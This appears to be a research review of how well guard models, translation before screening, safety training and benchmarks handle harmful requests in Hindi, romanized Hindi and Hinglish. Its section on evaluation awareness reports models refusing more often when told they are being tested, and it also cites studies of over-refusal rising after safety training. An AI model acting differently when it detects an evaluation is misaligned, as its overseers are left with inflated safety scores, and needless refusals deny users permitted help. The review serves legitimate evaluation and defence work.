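A company that finds its product less safe in Hindi or Hinglish can screen messages with a guard model, translate them into English before screening, or give the main model more safety training. Screening and translation leave the main model unchanged, so a company can use them even if it builds on someone else's model. All three have helped in some tests, but those tests mostly used text in native scripts. Almost nobody has measured how well they work on the Hinglish that people type.

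### A guard model trained on Indian languages

*IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a guard model for English and ten Indian languages, including Hindi. The team took labeled prompts and responses from a public collection that covers general harms, jailbreaks and culturally sensitive subjects such as caste and religion. The cultural material was in Hindi and the rest was in English. They used Google Translate to produce versions in the other languages and kept the original safety labels, which gave about 33,400 entries per language. They trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on this data to label a user's prompt and a model's response as safe or unsafe.

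The table compares IndicGuard with CultureGuard, an earlier multilingual guard, on Hindi user prompts. A guard gets a high F1 score by catching unsafe prompts without flagging safe ones, and a perfect score is 1.

| Hindi test prompts | IndicGuard | CultureGuard |
|---|---|---|
| General harms | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| Culturally sensitive subjects | 0.849 | 0.822 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.932 | 0.918 |
| All | 0.887 | 0.831 |

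IndicGuard does almost as well in Hindi as in English, where it scores 0.891. Its lead over CultureGuard is harder to judge, because the test prompts went through the same translation process as IndicGuard's training data.

IndicGuard's reported lead over CultureGuard on responses (0.890 to 0.833 in Hindi) is probably too large. In every language, CultureGuard's overall response score is identical to its score without jailbreaks. It scored 0.949 on the Hindi jailbreaks alone, which should probably have raised its overall Hindi score, so someone may have copied the wrong column. Without jailbreaks, IndicGuard leads by only 2.8 points in Hindi.

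Bramhecha and colleagues credit the cultural and jailbreak data with steady improvements, but they base this on one model's scores on different sets of test prompts. When they trained separate versions, the Hindi score was 0.845 with general data only, 0.841 with cultural data added, and 0.842 with both cultural and jailbreak data added.

IndicGuard also works fairly well in six languages that were absent from its training data. Its F1 score on prompts was 0.839 in Nepali, 0.829 in Assamese, 0.806 in Maithili, 0.791 in Sanskrit, 0.769 in Dogri and 0.753 in Konkani, compared with an average of 0.880 for the languages in its training data. Five of the six are usually written in Devanagari, and Assamese uses nearly the same script as Bengali, so the training data already included these scripts or a close match. The results don't show that IndicGuard can handle Hindi in Latin letters. Bramhecha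 and colleagues describe mixed-language text as one of the challenges it addresses, but they report no results for Hinglish or romanized Hindi.

They also report that IndicGuard never flagged a harmless prompt in XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal. However, their percentages fit a test of 450 prompts in which only one counted as safe. The guard flagged 263 of the other 449, which gives the reported 58.57 percent. The standard XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. If the team used that version, at least 63 of the 263 flags were on safe prompts, a false-alarm rate of at least 25 percent.

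### An outside test in Latin letters

*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested IndicGuard and two other guards in October on 2,049 Bengali prompts. Each prompt appeared in Bengali script, in Latin letters, and in a mixed version with about 40 percent of the words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The mixed version kept the remaining words in Bengali script, so the Latin-letter version is probably the better guide to Hinglish typed on a phone.

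The second guard comes from *PolyGuard* (2025), which covers 17 languages, including Hindi but not Bengali. The third is Meta's Llama Guard 3. The table shows the percentage of unsafe prompts that each guard missed and the percentage of safe prompts that it flagged.

| Guard | Missed, Bengali script | Missed, mixed | Missed, romanized | Safe prompts flagged, Bengali script | Safe prompts flagged, romanized |
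|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 | 1.0 | 19.8 |

IndicGuard and PolyGuard performed almost as well when prompts mixed languages, but missed about twice as many unsafe prompts when the text was in Latin letters. PolyGuard did about as well as IndicGuard in Bengali script, despite having no Bengali training data. IndicGuard's F1 score in Bengali script was 0.758, well below the 0.878 in its developers' test. No published test seems to compare the two guards on the same Hindi prompts, so IndicGuard's advantage in Hindi remains unproven.

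Some of the misses are debatable, because Kabir and colleagues count insulting prompts as unsafe when testing guards, yet expect a chat model to answer them usefully. The results are clearer for the most dangerous requests. IndicGuard caught 83.6 percent of these in Bengali script and 48.5 percent in Latin letters, while PolyGuard caught 83.8 and 55.5 percent.

A guard that misses this much can still help. Without a filter, six chat models complied with an average of 35.8 percent of harmful requests in Bengali script. IndicGuard cut this to 16.5 percent, and it cut the rate for requests in Latin letters from 34.0 to 22.6 percent. Asking each model to classify the request before answering lowered compliance by only about five percentage points. These compliance rates are rough, because the two LLM judges agreed on whether a model had complied only 48.2 percent of the time, and a third model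 settled the rest. A drawback of the filter is that it also blocked 63.1 percent of the insulting prompts in Bengali script.

### Training a filter on every written form

Kabir and colleagues also trained their own filter, starting from MuRIL, a small Google language model for Indian languages. They made one version for each written form and another that combined all three. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for sorting prompts into four levels of severity.

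| Training data | Test in Bengali script | Test in mixed text | Test in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali script only | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Mixed text only | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Latin letters only | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

Training MuRIL in one script barely carried over to the other, even though its pretraining had included romanized text. Adding romanized examples raised the score in Latin letters by 45 points without lowering the score in Bengali script. The combined version used 7,172 prompts in three forms each, which is a manageable amount of data for a company.

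The filter missed at most 1 percent of unsafe prompts in any form, but it would probably do worse in a product. More than four-fifths of the safe test prompts are customer complaints that the team built from templates, and the same templates appear in the training data. A filter could learn to recognize the templates without learning much about harm. A single program romanized both the training and test prompts, so the test lacks the spelling variation of real messages.

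Results for romanized Hindi are scarcer and no better. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested whether five open systems, including two current multilingual guards, could tell hateful sentences from harmless ones with similar wording. The more capable systems did better in nine of eleven languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and romanized Hindi. The Arabic result suggests that Latin letters may not be the only problem. Changing the score at which a guard flags a message can't fix this, because a guard near chance gives harmful and harmless messages similar scores.

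Sabadin and colleagues also warn that a test that reports only false alarms can make a system seem fair to a language it handles poorly. In Bengali, for example, IndicGuard flagged fewer safe prompts when they were written in Latin letters, but it also missed many unsafe ones, so the drop in false alarms alone would be misleading.

A guard can support many languages without covering Hinglish. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) supports 46 languages, but the translation instructions for its training data call for Hindi in Devanagari and rule out romanized Hinglish. *CREST* (2025) aims to cover 100 languages using training data machine-translated into 13. *LionGuard 2* (2025) offers a more promising approach, with a small classifier for Singapore's mixture of English, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil. It adds a light classifier to an existing multilingual model, so training takes little compute, and a team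 could build a Hinglish filter the same way.

### Translating into English before screening

An English-only filter can screen other languages if the text is translated first. In *X-Guard* (2025), a language detector sends English text straight to a safety classifier and routes everything else through a translation model first. If a message contains passages in several languages, the model translates them one at a time. This is less suitable for Hinglish, where a single sentence may combine Hindi grammar with English nouns. A detector could also mistake Hinglish written in Latin letters for English and send it to the classifier untranslated.

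*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, May 2026) provides the best measurement of what translation changes. Students in Punjab, Karnataka, Ghana and Nigeria wrote prompts that led image generators to produce pictures they themselves considered harmful. The team ran the code-mixed prompts through two filters, Google's guard model ShieldGemma and the toxicity scorer Perspective API, then translated the non-English parts with Google Translate and ran the prompts through again. The table gives percentages of all the code-mixed prompts.

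| Result | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in neither version | 92.97 | 74.10 |
| Flagged only in English | 2.13 | 5.27 |
| Flagged only in the mixed original | 1.57 | 4.97 |
| Flagged in both versions | 3.33 | 15.66 |

ShieldGemma flagged only 5.46 percent of the prompts in English, so the 2.13 percent means that it passed 39 percent of those flagged prompts in their mixed form. In one example from the paper, a filter missed a prompt containing the word *masjid* but flagged the translation, which used "mosque". The paper doesn't specify which of the two filters was used.

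Rastogi and colleagues emphasize the prompts that escaped the filters because of language mixing, but the filters also missed some translated prompts that they had flagged in the original. ShieldGemma flagged 2.13 percent of prompts only in translation and 1.57 percent only in the original, so its total rose by only about half a point. Perspective API's total rose by 0.3 points. Blocking a prompt if either version is flagged would keep all the detections. ShieldGemma would then flag 7.03 percent of prompts, compared with 4.90 percent for the originals alone.

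A filter that flags more prompts isn't necessarily better at screening. The organizers encouraged students to write prompts that looked harmless but led to harmful pictures, so a text filter could reasonably pass many of them. The results also combine Indian and African languages and come from prompts for image generators, so they don't give a rate for Hinglish chat.

Translation can remove the words that make a message abusive. A caste name used as an insult may become an ordinary occupation, such as "cobbler". Slang may become a literal phrase that makes no sense, and an unusual romanized spelling may stay untranslated. Giving the filter the original text along with the translation could help it catch these messages.

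Converting romanized Hindi to Devanagari may be a better first step than translating it, because conversion keeps the original words. In medical triage of real messages to an Indian maternal health service, this kind of conversion nearly closed the accuracy gap between scripts. It might also help IndicGuard and PolyGuard, which did much better in Bengali script than in Latin letters, but nobody seems to have tested it for safety screening.

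No one seems to have published how much delay translation adds to screening Hindi or Hinglish messages. The delay should grow with message length, because most translation models write their output token by token, whereas a guard model only has to write a short label. For example, a translator that produces 100 tokens per second would add about half a second to a 50-token message and five seconds to a 500-token one. A product can hide some of this delay by starting its answer during screening and holding it back until the result arrives, but this wastes computing whenever the filter blocks the message.

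### Safety training beyond English

Extra training could fix the main model, but few studies have tried it. Krasnodębska and colleagues note that most work on multilingual safety only evaluates models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, October 2026) describes the most useful recent experiment and reports attack success, over-refusal and general ability before and after training.

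The team wanted harmful prompts in many languages, but well-aligned models often refuse to translate them. The team therefore had a model replace the harmful words in each English prompt with labeled blanks, translate the harmless template, and fill in the blanks in the new language. Filling the blanks with harmless words instead produced matching prompts that a model should answer. Some versions used local groups, events or institutions. The team built the training set from 2,000 English prompts, each of which could produce up to 15 harmful versions in each of 44 languages.

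Researchers first trained four small open models on examples of refusals and helpful answers, then used preference training, which rewards the better of two replies. The table shows results in percent for the original model and after each stage of training. Attack success and over-refusal are averages across up to 60 languages.

| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal | Math score |
|---|---|---|---|
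| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |

Attack success had fallen in all four models by the end of training. The first stage, training on examples, made three of them refuse more harmless prompts. The second stage, preference training, reversed most of that increase in Llama and all of it in Apertus-8B, but Olmo still refused about seven times as many harmless prompts as before training. Stopping after the first stage could therefore worsen the needless refusals that already affect Hindi users.

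The true over-refusal rates may be lower, because human reviewers agreed with only 65 percent of the "harmless" labels they checked. But Llama's refusal rate also rose from 4.6 to 24.8 percent on OR-Bench, a separate over-refusal test. Neuwinger and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts are harmful, so some of those refusals are correct.

The loss in mathematics is large, especially for Llama, which dropped 15.5 points. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instruction data they mixed in with the safety examples caused it. If so, better data would reduce the loss, and a developer who adds safety examples during a model's original training might avoid most of it.

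Results improved nearly as much in languages missing from the training set as in those it included. This fits the earlier finding that English-only training reduces toxic writing in Hindi, and it suggests that a developer doesn't need thousands of original examples in every Indian language. The result doesn't show that 2,000 examples are enough, because the team expanded them heavily. The averages also don't show how much results in Hindi improved.

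*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) describes a way to change a model's internal numbers directly, without retraining. Its test used 313 harmful requests machine-translated into Bengali and six other languages, but not Hindi.

No published experiment seems to measure refusal and over-refusal before and after safety training on Hinglish. Gupta and colleagues recommend adding mixed-language attacks to safety training. For making that data, their survey cites a study in which a model trained on a small, filtered set of artificial mixed-language text did better than one trained on the full set. Kabir and colleagues' filter transferred poorly between scripts, which is another reason to include romanized examples, although a large chat model may transfer better than a small classifier.

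### Are models built for India safer?

Outside tests provide no evidence that adapting a model for Indian languages makes it safer. Sarvam-M refused harmful Hindi requests about as often as the general models did, and it may have been easier to persuade in Hindi than in English.

Kabir and colleagues tested six chat models, including TigerLLM, which was built for Bengali. TigerLLM had the lowest share of appropriate responses in Bengali script, at 72.2 percent against an average of 78.3 percent. Its share fell to 59.9 percent for Bengali in Latin letters. TigerLLM is much smaller than the other models whose sizes are public, so its size may explain the result better than its specialization.

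A developer could show how adaptation affects a model's safety by publishing its refusal and over-refusal rates in English, Devanagari Hindi and Hinglish from before and after the adaptation. Comparing Sarvam-M with an unrelated model can't isolate that effect, because the two differ in too many other ways.

### Translated prompts and people's own words

Most of these repairs have been tested only on translated or artificial prompts. IndicGuard's own results, the weight-editing test and the main results on safety training all rely on such prompts. The students wrote their image prompts in their own words, but they were trying to make a system fail, which most users aren't.

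Kabir and colleagues' test includes 108 prompts based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports, which give some idea of what translated prompts miss. The six chat models responded appropriately to 53.9 percent of these in Bengali script, compared with about 81 percent of the prompts from two largely translated collections. The prompts also cover different subjects, so translation alone doesn't explain the gap. Still, a fix that works on translated English prompts could fail on harms specific to South Asia.

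Of these repairs, only converting romanized text to native script has been tested on ordinary users' messages, and that test measured medical triage.

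## How far can the benchmark scores be trusted?

Most published safety scores for Indian languages come from a few benchmarks. One is *Inspect India Evals*, a July 2026 paper that carries the name of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. It contains six tests, and the table covers only its multilingual safety module.

| Benchmark | Date | Languages | Prompts per language (total) | Script | Origin of the prompts | Scoring | Newest model tested |
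|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompositeHarm | 2026 | English, Hindi, 4 others | 280 (1,680) | Native | English, machine-translated, corrected by students | Llama judge | GPT-OSS 20B |
| IndicJR, by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | February 2026 | Hindi, 11 others | About 3,770 (45,216) | Native, romanized, alternating | Wikipedia passages and templates in each language | Fixed rules | Grok-4 |
| IndicSafe, by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | March 2026 | Hindi, 11 others | 500 (6,000) | Native | Written in English about South Asian harms, translated by native speakers | GPT-4o judge | Claude Sonnet 4 |
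| *Inspect India Evals*, safety module | July 2026 | English, Hindi, 3 others | 50 (250) | Native | Translated | Keywords, then Llama 3.1 8B | Sarvam-M |
| IndicSafeEval, by Mondal and colleagues | September 2026 | English, Hindi, 3 others | 1,800 (9,000) | Native | English, Google Translate | Gemini 2.5 Flash judge | Sarvam-M |
| Test-awareness study, by Garg and colleagues | October 2026 | English, Hindi, 4 others | 399 (2,394) | Native | English, translated by Claude Opus or IndicTrans2 | Gemma-4-31B judge | Sarvam-M |

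None of the six benchmarks consists of requests that ordinary Hindi speakers wrote in Hindi. Only IndicJR includes text in Latin letters, and a program produced that text. Another benchmark, Indi-RomCoM, from Das and colleagues, contains Hinglish with varied spelling, but it mostly measures ability rather than safety.

All the models in the last column date from 2025. At least one developer has since run IndicSafe on a newer model, Evon v3.3. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 86.5 percent accuracy on 5,965 of the prompts. The original IndicSafe paper doesn't report accuracy, so this figure can't be compared directly with the older results. Evon's developers warn that safety scores don't guarantee safe deployment.

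### Telling a model that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If a model refuses more often when it detects a test, its score overstates how safely it responds to ordinary users. Garg and colleagues measured how large this effect can be by putting one of five short texts, or cues, before each request. Every cue describes the model as a helpful AI assistant, and four add a note.

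The table shows how many percentage points each note added to the refusal rate for harmful requests, averaged over four models. The English and Hindi columns are calculated from the paper's rates for each model.

| Note | English | Hindi | All six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responses are logged for service quality | +2.8 | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Responses are logged and an AI safety team reviews them | +5.8 | +5.0 | +7.1 |
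| A configuration tag marks the session as a safety test | +7.5 | +6.9 | +9.0 |
| This is a formal safety test, and unsafe responses count as failures | +10.6 | +11.2 | +13.8 |

The strongest note raised refusals by an average of 14.4 points across the five Indian languages, with the smallest rise in Hindi. A test that models recognize would therefore probably exaggerate safety about equally in Hindi and English, so the comparison between those two languages would remain valid.

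The comparison with Tamil might not be reliable. Without a note, the models' refusal rate for harmful requests was 7.8 points lower in Tamil than in English, but with the strongest note the gap was 2.5 points. If models recognize a test, their scores could therefore hide most of a real gap. Some of the narrowing may come from the wording of the notes, because the team checked the Hindi and Bengali versions but drafted the Tamil, Telugu and Kannada ones with the help of machine translation.

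The most useful comparison is between the two logging notes, since neither mentions a test. Changing the stated purpose of the logging from service quality to safety review raised refusals by 4.6 points on average, with increases in all 24 combinations of model and language. Being recorded evidently affects these models' refusals less than being checked for safety.

That doesn't prove the models concluded they were being tested. The safety-review note also mentions usage policies, and the strongest note comes close to stating that helping with a harmful request is the wrong answer. A model could treat either one as an instruction to be careful. A plain reminder about usage policies, with no mention of logging or testing, would help separate the two explanations.

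*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found a similar contrast when models themselves brought up being tested. In its cleanest comparison, refusals were 3.94 points higher after a model had written a sentence about a safety test than when researchers cut that sentence out. For sentences about a capabilities test, the difference was 0.77 points and could be due to chance.

Garg and colleagues tested only explicit cues, which is the main limit of their study. Ordinary benchmark prompts don't state that they are tests, so a model would have to recognize the test from the prompt alone and then act on that. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models can tell test transcripts from real ones much better than chance. It also distinguishes between recognizing a test, saying so, and acting on it.

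Evidence is mixed on whether models act differently when they suspect a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one study of open reasoning models found that mentioning a test had little effect on their behavior, while another found that it raised refusals in Kimi K2.5. Garg and colleagues turned reasoning off, so their models couldn't write out a suspicion before answering. Their 14.4-point result shows that models can respond strongly to a test cue, but subtracting that number from an ordinary benchmark score would be a mistake.

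### How well judges agree with native speakers

Five Indian languages appear in both Garg and colleagues' study and IndicSafe. The table gives Cohen's kappa for their judges.

| Comparison | Hindi | Bengali | Kannada | Tamil | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues' judge and a native speaker | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Garg and colleagues' judge and a second LLM judge | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
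| IndicSafe's judge and bilingual annotators | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The low Telugu figure depends on very few requests. Each native speaker reviewed 320 labels, but these covered only 16 requests, which four models had answered under five cues. Four of the requests account for 46 of the 68 disagreements in Telugu. Without them, the reviewer would have agreed with 218 of 240 labels, or about 91 percent, close to the 92.8 percent in Tamil. The Hindi kappa of 0.91 is also based on only 16 requests, and a different 16 could have given a lower value.

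The second LLM judge did not reveal the Telugu problem. It labeled a larger sample, in which the requests that caused the problem may have been rarer or absent. Two language models can also make the same mistake, so agreement between them is a poor substitute for review by a native speaker.

IndicSafe's average kappa of about 0.64 between GPT-4o and human annotators doesn't show that GPT-4o is a worse judge than Gemma. The annotators had to choose among four overlapping labels, and their agreement with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.67. Garg and colleagues' reviewers had an easier task, since they only had to accept or reject the judge's label.

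Kappa also doesn't show whether the judge's errors raise or lower a score. In Telugu, all of the judge's disputed labels made the models look safer. Mondal and colleagues' judge erred in the other direction, counting 4 to 8 more successful attacks per 100 responses than human annotators did in each of four Indian languages. Those differences compare totals, which can be close even when the judge and the annotators disagree about many individual responses.

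*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warns that LLM judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages and that many studies rely on a single judge. But when *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) translated text back into English and had it judged again, the average result hardly changed. The correlation between individual results was only about 0.8, so averages can be fairly reliable even when many individual labels are not.

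A judge may also rate a response as safe when the model didn't understand the prompt. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages, including Bengali but not Hindi. In 22 configurations, models gave unsafe responses most often in English, possibly because they hadn't understood the other languages. The researchers checked xAI's Grok models, where this seemed most likely, and found that they had misunderstood the prompt in only 2.2 percent of responses. Small open models probably misunderstand more often.

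IndicJR avoids LLM judges, but its rules can count a helpful answer to a harmless task as a jailbreak.

### What translation does to a harmful request

Translators have to choose how strong each harmful word should be. "Kill" can become the ambiguous *maarna* or the explicit *hatya karna* ("to murder"). Slang often turns into textbook Hindi, so an angry, casual request may sound like a formal inquiry.

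Softening a prompt can make a model look less safe than it is, because the model may help with a request it no longer has a good reason to refuse. Formal wording could make a model look safer than it would be in casual chat, if that wording is closer to what the model saw in safety training.

The problem persists with human translation. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri told IndicSafe's translators to preserve harmful intent but use a formal or neutral style unless the context required otherwise. Reviewers then checked 720 of the 6,000 translations and replaced 28, or about 4 percent. If the other 5,280 were of similar quality, about 200 of them also needed replacing.

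Zhang and colleagues found worse problems in MultiJail, the set of translated prompts that Deng and colleagues introduced in 2023. Native speakers reviewed 945 translations into Bengali, Chinese and Thai and found notable problems in 11 percent. In one translation, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Some of the English originals were also doubtful, as an LLM judge rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless.

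Bad translations explained little of the overall pattern, however. A prompt can be harder to handle safely in a given language than its difficulty in English and the language's general difficulty would predict. Zhang and colleagues estimated this gap for each prompt in each language. Translation quality accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in the gap, though severe errors were behind some of the most extreme cases. The method can't detect a change that affects every prompt in a language equally. If translation made all the Bengali prompts more formal, the effect would count as part of Bengali's general difficulty.

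Researchers often check translations with automatic similarity scores, which are even less suited to detecting when a prompt has lost its harmful meaning. Mondal and colleagues used LaBSE, a model that represents sentences from different languages as lists of numbers. They took an average similarity of 0.845 between the English and Hindi prompts as evidence that the translations had preserved the intent. But two sentences can get a high similarity score even if they differ in the one word that makes a request dangerous.

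In a simplified example, a sentence has one number for its topic and another for its harmfulness. The original is (9, 3) and a softened translation is (9, 1). Their cosine similarity, the measure used with LaBSE, is:

(9 × 9 + 3 × 1) ÷ (√90 × √82) ≈ 0.98

The translation has lost two-thirds of its harmfulness and still gets a nearly perfect score. The same thing can happen with real sentence representations, although they have no separate number for harm. Garg and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in the tool they used, COMET-Kiwi, which estimates accuracy and fluency but not whether a harmful request is still harmful.

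Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) tested this more directly in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*. They translated English test sets into 11 languages, including Hindi, and had an LLM judge classify each version of a safety prompt as harmful or harmless without seeing the others. Of the prompts the judge called harmful in English, it called 6.2 percent harmless in Hindi. Yet when the same judge compared the translations with the originals, it rated 99.6 percent of them faithful across all languages.

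The true share of prompts that were no longer harmful after translation is probably below 6.2 percent, because the judge was unreliable. It matched the test sets' labels for 88.7 percent of prompts in English and 87.2 percent in Hindi. Al Sahili and colleagues treat that small drop as a rough sign of how much translation changed the prompts, and say only human labels could separate translation errors from the judge's errors.

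*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) checked separately whether translation preserved the meaning and the harmful intent of requests, a safeguard that Indian benchmarks could adopt. In four lower-resource languages, an LLM judge rated the intent as preserved in 93.6 to 100 percent of translated requests. The study also defined a stricter set of prompts that three LLM judges had all accepted.

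### A perfect score on five prompts

All five models tested in *Inspect India Evals* (Sarvam-M, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Llama 3.1 8B) refused every harmful request in the multilingual safety module. But each model received only five requests from the module, which covers five languages. A model that normally refuses 80 percent of such requests would refuse all five about a third of the time.

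The paper presents its results as preliminary. It calls for at least 50 prompts per test, and for 80 or more to check whether safety behaviors hold up in individual languages. It gives the size of the full module as 250 prompts (50 in each of five languages) in one place and 200 in another.

The scoring is another weakness. A keyword search labeled the clear cases, and Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models being tested, judged the rest. A keyword search can mistake a reply that apologizes and then helps for a refusal. Small samples also make scores erratic. On the paper's knowledge test, Llama scored 0 percent in English and 60 percent in Gujarati, apparently on five questions in each language.

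Even within the same paper, some failure rates are high. The models resisted only 40 to 80 percent of jailbreak attempts spread over three messages. Some questions about India's digital identity and payment systems called for an answer and others for a refusal, and the models handled 20 to 100 percent of them correctly.

Results for a single model vary just as much across other studies. Sarvam-M refused all five requests here. In Hindi, it refused 80.4 percent of Garg and colleagues' harmful requests but clearly refused only 21.7 percent of Mondal and colleagues' persuasive prompts. All three figures could be accurate, because models refuse persuasive prompts much less often than plain ones and the studies defined refusal differently.

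Al Sahili and colleagues' results show how much a model's refusal rate can change when only the prompts change. They tested two small models on several sets of harmful prompts, with the same LLM judge throughout. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

| Harmful prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, English | Llama-3.1-8B, Hindi | Qwen2.5-7B, English | Qwen2.5-7B, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unsafe questions | 97.5 | 86.4 | 81.5 | 83.9 |
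| JailbreakBench, plain requests | 94.0 | 84.0 | 91.0 | 82.0 |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial requests | 28.9 | 32.2 | 18.9 | 58.9 |

Qwen refused 9 points less often in Hindi than in English on JailbreakBench and 40 points more often on WildJailbreak. A study that used only one of these benchmarks could have concluded that Qwen was clearly less safe or clearly safer in Hindi, depending on which one it used. Part of the increase on WildJailbreak may be general caution, since Qwen also refused more of the harmless XSTest questions in Hindi (19.8 percent) than in English (6.4 percent).

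The number of attempts also matters. Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt ten times and found that in low-resource languages, models more often gave both safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt. IndicSafe, IndicSafeEval and the study by Garg and colleagues each collected one response per model to each version of a prompt, so they can't show how often a model that refused once would comply if the user asked again.

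## What should be tested before serving several hundred million speakers?

A company launching a chat assistant for India's Hindi speakers can't rely on published scores, because most come from translated Devanagari prompts and older models. It has to test its own product, but it can't test everything.

### What a full test would cover

Safety can vary along at least seven dimensions, and a good result at one point on a dimension doesn't guarantee a good result at another.

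| Dimension | Versions to test | Reason to test them separately |
|---|---|---|
| Form of language | English, Devanagari Hindi, romanized Hindi, Hinglish | Two guard models missed about twice as many unsafe Bengali prompts in Latin letters as in Bengali script |
| Behavior | Refusal, over-refusal, abuse, honesty | Models refused harmful requests about as often in Hindi as in English, but refused more harmless ones |
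| Harm category | Ten categories, including local harms | Small models did badly on sensitive Indian subjects even in English |
| Pressure | Plain requests, attacks | Persuasive rewording raised attack success in Hindi by 20 to 42 points |
| Length | One message, several messages | Longer attacks worked on models that resisted single translated requests |
| Channel | Text, voice | Speech recognition can change a word before it reaches the model |
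| System | Model alone, finished product | A filter can stop a harmful answer or block a harmless question |

Tests could reasonably cover ten harm categories: violence, weapons, illegal drugs, self-harm, sexual exploitation, cybercrime, financial fraud, dangerous health claims, caste and religious abuse, and rumors about elections or communal violence. The fraud tests need local examples involving Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and UPI, the main payment network. In *Inspect India Evals*, for example, a model should refuse to help forge an Aadhaar document but should explain how to enroll. Wrongly refusing to explain enrollment hurts rural, elderly and first-time users most.

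The last row of the table follows advice in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The brief covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and computer-security threats, but its reasoning applies to other harms. If a product fails in Hinglish, its developer needs to know whether the model, the filter or both failed, because they need different fixes.

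Testing every combination would be very expensive. For refusal alone, four forms of language, ten harm categories, two levels of pressure, two lengths and two channels make 320 combinations. At 300 prompts per combination, the test would need 96,000 prompts, and running them on both the model and the finished product would produce 192,000 responses.

### What public tests already cover

The table shows the main public tests for Hindi. A dash means that no public test appears to exist.

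| Test | Devanagari Hindi | Romanized Hindi | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Garg and colleagues, IndicSafe, CompositeHarm | Ifebi and colleagues, using text that a program romanized | Banerjee and colleagues, Aswal and Jaiswal, both on older models |
| Harmless requests | Garg and colleagues, IndicSafe | – | – |
| Attacks in one message | IndicSafeEval | IndicJR, on harmless tasks only | Aswal and Jaiswal, on older models |
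| Attacks over several messages | *Helpful to a Fault*, *Inspect India Evals* | – | – |
| Recognizing abuse | IndicGuard's test prompts | Sabadin and colleagues | Indi-RomCoM, though the abuse itself may not be in Hinglish |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | *Pushback in a Haystack*, Sattigeri | – | – |

Most of the gaps are in the forms that people type on their phones. Where the table does list a test, the evidence is often weak, because some tests used very few prompts or have no English results for comparison. Voice is missing from the table because the published test of spoken jailbreaks includes no Indian language. There is also little evidence on complete products, since most researchers test either a model or a filter.

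### How many prompts are enough

If a model fails on a share p of requests of some kind, the chance that a test of n independent requests finds no failures is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of finding none is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

At scale, even a small share of harmful requests adds up to a large number. If, hypothetically, people send a product 100 million Hindi and Hinglish messages a day and one in 1,000 asks for something harmful, the product receives 100,000 harmful requests a day.

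| Requests tested, with no failures | Failure rate still possible | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 6,000 |
| 80 | 3.75% | 3,750 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

A perfect score on 50 or 80 prompts, the sizes that *Inspect India Evals* calls for, would rule out a high failure rate, but the model could still fail thousands of times a day. In the same example, a model that needlessly refused 1 percent of harmless messages would refuse about a million a day.

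Comparing two languages takes more prompts than ruling out a high failure rate. Suppose a model refuses 98 percent of harmful requests in English and 96 percent in Hinglish, so that it fails twice as often in Hinglish. The number of independent prompts needed in each language is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.04) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,140

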